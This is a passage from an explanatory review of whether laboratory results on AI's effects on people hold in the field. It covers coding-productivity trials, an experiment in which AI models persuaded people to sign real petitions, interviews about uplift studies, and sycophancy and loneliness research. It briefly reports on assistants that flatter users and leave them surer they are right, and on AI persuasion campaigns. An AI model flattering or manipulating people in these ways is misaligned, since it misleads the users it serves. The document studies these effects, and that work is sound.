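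Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide much of the time AI saves, as an invented example shows. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 60% of the time on 30 of them and 5% on the other 70, so the true saving is 21.5%. If the developer withholds half of the 30, the experiment will show a saving of about 15%, and if the developer withholds all 30, it will show 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 20% using assumptions that deliberately favoured high speedups, to see what selection might be hiding.

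METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. When participants bring their own situations, the sample is realistic only if they don't mind which condition they are assigned to. Experiments in which people give up an assistant for a while would face the same difficulty.

Studies of real output avoid the problem because nobody has to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked one company's developers over 28 months. Most did not use AI at the start. The company then ordered everyone to double their output, and by the end AI tools were writing most of the code. Such a study can show how people's output changes along with their tools, but without random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the order. Developers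 can also sometimes double their measured output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* reports that estimates elsewhere range from no effect to 40% more accepted pull requests, and that some early gains faded after a few months.

| Study | Task | People | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 experiment | One web server | 95 developers | Time | 55.8% less |
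| Company trials | Ordinary work | 4,867 employees | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| METR, early 2025 | Own projects | 16 experienced developers | Time | 19% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | Own projects, minus those withheld | 57 developers | Time | 4% to 18% less, not significant |

No two rows in the table differ in only one respect. METR's two experiments come closest, because ten developers took part in both. Those developers were slower with AI in the first experiment and faster with it in the second. The tools had improved by then, but the developers also selected their tasks differently.

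The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the setting. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and counted 187 measures related to productivity, of which a typical study used about five. Findings based on opinions were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones. A company that surveyed its developers and then counted their output could easily mistake this difference between measures for a difference between laboratory and field.

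### Changing minds and getting signatures

Research on AI persuasion has mostly measured what people think, but critics worry about what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both in the same people. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI model tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition about a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, while others talked to an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page.

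The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, they also made people 6.1 points more likely to give a small sum to the organisation behind the petition rather than to another charity or to nobody. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, so on average attitudes and behaviour moved in the same direction.

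Ranking the conditions by their effect on support did not predict their ranking by effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The effects of the eight strategies on signing were also fairly close together, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so random error would have made any real relationship look weaker.

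Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for increasing support, which matches the earlier experiment on 707 political issues. But it was the worst for collecting signatures. Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques collected the most. A campaign that picked its chatbot by its effect on opinions would therefore have picked the one that collected the fewest signatures.

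Hackenburg and colleagues found a plausible reason. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and raised signing mostly among people who already supported it but had not yet acted. A further check indicated that this pattern was not just due to supporters' ratings already being near the top of the scale.

This weakens conclusions from experiments that measure only attitudes or intentions, such as Cheng and colleagues' experiment on people's willingness to repair a relationship. If the petition results apply here too, the reply that most changes how people feel about a quarrel may not have the largest effect on their behavior.

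The signatures were real, but the study was not a field test. The researchers arranged the conversations and paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. As with other AI persuasion, the effect on a population would also depend on how many people started such a conversation.

### What people who run these studies worry about

The practical problems in the coding trials also affect other research on AI and people. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run "uplift" studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. The 16 studies the interviewees had worked on had a median of 110 participants, and six were about biology or biological risks.

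Researchers repeatedly raised concerns about realism. One who gave volunteers a simulated computer network to attack wondered whether it was close enough to a real one, adding that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift". Another pointed out that a study has to restrict people to one route to a goal, so even if AI doesn't help along that route, it may still help along others.

Participants are also often stand-ins for the people researchers want to study. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, and one team used law students because lawyers' time costs too much. Participants' experience with AI also matters, because a complete novice may gain nothing from a tool that would help the same person six months later.

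People in the comparison group aren't supposed to use AI, but they can open a free chatbot in another window. If an assistant raises scores by 10 points and 30% of the comparison group secretly use it, the measured effect will be 7 points. The assistant may also change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, even though its version number hadn't changed.

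Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. A long study in people's normal surroundings is more realistic, but it gives the comparison group more chances to cheat and the developer more chances to update the model. A short session in a supervised room prevents both but is less realistic. Paskov and colleagues don't estimate how much each problem distorts results, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

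Some interviewees wanted shared libraries of standard tasks. These would make studies easier to compare, but could also lead everyone to repeat the same unrepresentative tasks unless someone sampled them from real use. Companies often release a new version to some users before others. Another suggestion was to choose those users at random, which would help more with matched comparisons and let researchers measure the version's effects in ordinary use without recruiting anyone.

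A company could, for example, give a less flattering version of its assistant to a random tenth of its users for a month, then ask a sample from each group how their recent conflicts had turned out. Researchers could test the same two versions in the laboratory during that month. Neither the version of the assistant nor the timing could then explain any difference between the laboratory and field results.

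### Which results have carried over

In the main experiments on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann, and Ibrahim and colleagues all studied paid participants who talked to assistants that the researchers had set up. Hackenburg and colleagues did the same in their persuasion experiments. None of these experiments was paired with a field test. Chat logs show how often signs of dependence occur, but not whether the assistant caused them.

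The 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues and the month-long French trial, both on loneliness, are the closest to a matched pair of laboratory and field studies. Their results point in opposite directions, but the studies also differed in length, subject and comparison, so it isn't clear that the setting caused the disagreement.

| Kind of finding | Laboratory, survey or journal result | Field or later result | What happened |
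|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in work psychology | 71 effects | Same direction for 69 | Mostly carried over, perhaps smaller |
| Effects in social psychology | 80 effects | Opposite direction for 21 | Often reversed |
| Nudges | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | Shrank, mostly because of selective publication |
| What sways Swiss voters | Large penalty for some origins | Nearly the same penalty | Carried over, except for the overall rate |
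| What sways German employers | No penalty for a Turkish name | 7-point penalty | Did not carry over |
| Coding tools in ordinary jobs | 55.8% less time on one task | 26% more tasks completed | Shrank |
| Coding tools for experts on their own projects | The same early experiment | 19% more time in early 2025, probably less time since | Reversed, then probably reversed back |
| Companionship and loneliness | Less lonely after a short chat | Lonelier after a month of daily use | Opposite results, but not a matched test |
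| AI persuasion | Changed opinions and more signatures in paid surveys | None from these experiments | No matched field test |
| Sycophancy | Users surer that they are right after flattery than after criticism | None from these experiments | No matched field test |
| Dependence on an assistant | Heavier users more dependent, cause unclear | Logs show how common the signs are | No matched field test |
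| Help with symptoms | People who acted as patients did no better with AI | None from this experiment | No matched field test |
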